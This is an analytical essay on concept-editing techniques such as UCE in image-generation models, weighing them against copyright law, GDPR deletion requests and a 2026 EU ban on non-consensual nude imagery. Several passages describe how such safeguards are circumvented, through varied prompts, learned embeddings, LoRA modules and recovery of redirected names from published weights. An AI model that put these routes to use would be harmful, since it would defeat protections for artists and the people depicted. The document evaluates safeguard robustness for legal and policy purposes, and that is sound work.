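US copyright law, as Bogen and colleagues describe it, raises separate questions about the training data and the outputs. Building a training set and training a model on it may both involve copying her paintings, but the copying may still be lawful as fair use, a defence that permits some uses without a licence. In the most similar cases so far, courts have accepted intermediate copies made to generate new outputs. A finished picture can infringe if its expression is "substantially similar" to that of one of her paintings. Courts are less likely to excuse that as fair use, unless the picture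 parodies the original or comments on it.

Remapping the artist's name doesn't affect whether it was lawful to train on her paintings, because the company copied them before anyone edited the model. If a court found the copying unlawful, it could award statutory damages and even order the infringing material destroyed.

The company also couldn't use the edited model to argue that its pictures don't depend on her work. Independent creation is a defence to infringement, so a defendant might try to show that a model trained without the plaintiff's paintings would have produced the same picture. Bogen and colleagues consider this argument mistaken even for a properly retrained model. Other copies of her paintings, or works derived from them, may remain in the training data, and two training runs on identical data can give noticeably different models. An edited model is a much worse substitute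 for one trained without her paintings, because they helped to train it.

The edit and copyright law restrict different outputs. Copyright protects particular expression, not ideas. A style in general is probably closer to an idea, so a new picture in her manner may infringe nothing, yet the edit blocks it, along with lawful parodies. But a prompt that describes one of her paintings without naming her could still produce a near copy. Courts judge similarity case by case, and copying a colour scheme might be a problem with one work but not another, so no program can sort the infringing pictures from the rest.

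The painter may not care whether remapping counts as unlearning. If her complaint is that people type her name to get cheap imitations, remapping gives her much of what she wants. The company can make the edit within seconds or minutes of receiving her request. Its customers can't retrain the model or give it a learned embedding, so most of the recovery tests don't apply to them.

Users can still vary their wording, and in tests by Moon and colleagues, UCE left the unwanted style in 37% of images from varied prompts. The company would do well to add a filter that checks finished pictures, but the filter has to recognise the artist's style to work. Bogen and colleagues point out that a system may therefore have to hold information about a concept in order to keep it from users, even if its model has none.

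### A request to delete personal data

Suppose a man finds his family photographs in a training set and asks the company to delete them under Article 17 of the GDPR. His request concerns the data, and if he objects because nobody asked for his consent, the images the model generates may be irrelevant. Bogen and colleagues note that further inferences about him might even be acceptable, provided they rest on data processed with proper consent.

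Redirecting his name doesn't address this complaint, because the photographs stay in the dataset and their influence stays in the weights. In most cases the edit probably wouldn't change any generated pictures of him either. It changes the link between a name and a face, and a model is unlikely to have learned that link for a private person with only a few photographs online. Remapping therefore protects celebrities much better than the ordinary people who might invoke Article 17.

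Deleting the photographs and retraining would answer his complaint, but it is hard to decide what to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether the request should cover only pictures of him alone, or also family photographs, or street scenes where he is in the background. A company would need face-recognition software to find these pictures, and the software would miss some. The company would also have little time, since by their account California's privacy law gives a business 45 business days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. Companies could collect requests and retrain periodically, but each run would still be expensive.

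Whether Article 17 requires any of this is unsettled, but a 2019 ruling about Google by the EU's Court of Justice does provide a precedent for suppression. As Bogen and colleagues summarise it, Google had to stop showing certain results to people who searched for a person's name in the member states, but didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage. The court set a forgiving behavioural standard, asking for measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access to the links.

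If regulators treated image models like search engines, remapping a person's name would be a natural way to comply when that name produces a likeness. When Moon and colleagues tested UCE with varied prompts, the erased celebrity appeared in only 0.2% of images. However, a search engine can find and hide individual links, whereas remapping one person's name may also affect the images produced for other people's names.

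Suppression can also work against privacy, because a provider has to keep information about the people it is meant to keep out of the results. Bogen and colleagues mention that Facebook once asked people to upload their intimate images so it could find and remove copies. A list of redirected names is less sensitive than those images, but someone may be able to recover the names from published weights, as Deng, Li and colleagues showed. The origin standard is the right one for a privacy request, and a company that responds with an edit should say that it has not deleted anything.

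### A model that anyone can download

Publishing the weights changes what a safeguard has to withstand. Bogen and colleagues note that system-level guardrails can't be built into an open model, so whoever builds a service on the model has to add them. People who run it privately may add none.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, generate realistic material showing that person's intimate parts or showing them in sexually explicit activity. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*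 (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

A provider breaks the rule if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the rule if two conditions hold together:

1. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification of the system.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

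This duty concerns outputs. According to a recital explaining the article's purpose, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A model can therefore comply without meeting either the origin or the capacity standard. The recital's examples of suitable safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, filters and abuse detection. Concept editing isn't among them, but the list is open-ended.

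People who run a downloaded model privately can easily leave out any safeguard that isn't built into its weights. Cleaner training data and later changes such as concept edits both build safeguards into the weights. Remapping is therefore more useful for downloaded models than for hosted services, where the provider can also enforce safeguards outside the model.

Remapping also fits the ban poorly. The ban covers pictures that combine nudity with a recognisable person, each of which is lawful separately. Nude pictures that don't depict an identifiable person remain legal under this rule, provided they aren't child sexual abuse material. An editor can't list everyone who might become a victim, so she would have to redirect nudity as a whole, and the model would also lose the ability to produce life drawing and medical illustration.

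UCE only halved the number of flagged images on prompts that hint at nudity, which hardly counts as reliable prevention. The applications that prompted the ban typically start from a photograph of a real person. The photograph doesn't pass through the key and value matrices, which process only text, so redirecting the victim's name would not help. Redirecting nudity would help only to the extent that the application relies on text to produce it.

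How much resistance a provider must build in depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which neither the article nor the recital defines. According to the recital, safeguards must take account of foreseeable circumvention that falls short of such a modification. People who use open image models routinely load small files containing a learned embedding or a LoRA module. If regulators decide that this is not a significant modification, the recovery tests become relevant to compliance, and UCE's results would count heavily against relying on it alone. If they decide that it is, a provider could comply with a model that behaves well as published. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will accept comments until 8 January 2027.

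The ban also applies to people who use a system to make prohibited material, whether or not the provider built in adequate safeguards. It doesn't cover accidents, so someone who fine-tunes an edited model on harmless pictures and unexpectedly gets a prohibited image has not broken the rule on use. If she then publishes the model, though, she may face questions about her own safeguards.

When a provider's safeguards fail, the European Union requires corrective measures that are reasonable for the particular system, considering circumstances such as open-source release. A provider can quickly replace a model that it hosts. If it has published the weights, it can release a better edit but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

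Developers also have a duty to deal with child sexual abuse material in the training data itself. Bogen and colleagues single it out as a case where removing it from the training data may be necessary, though not sufficient. A developer who finds such images in a training set can't meet this duty by redirecting a few words, even if the edited model never produces anything similar.
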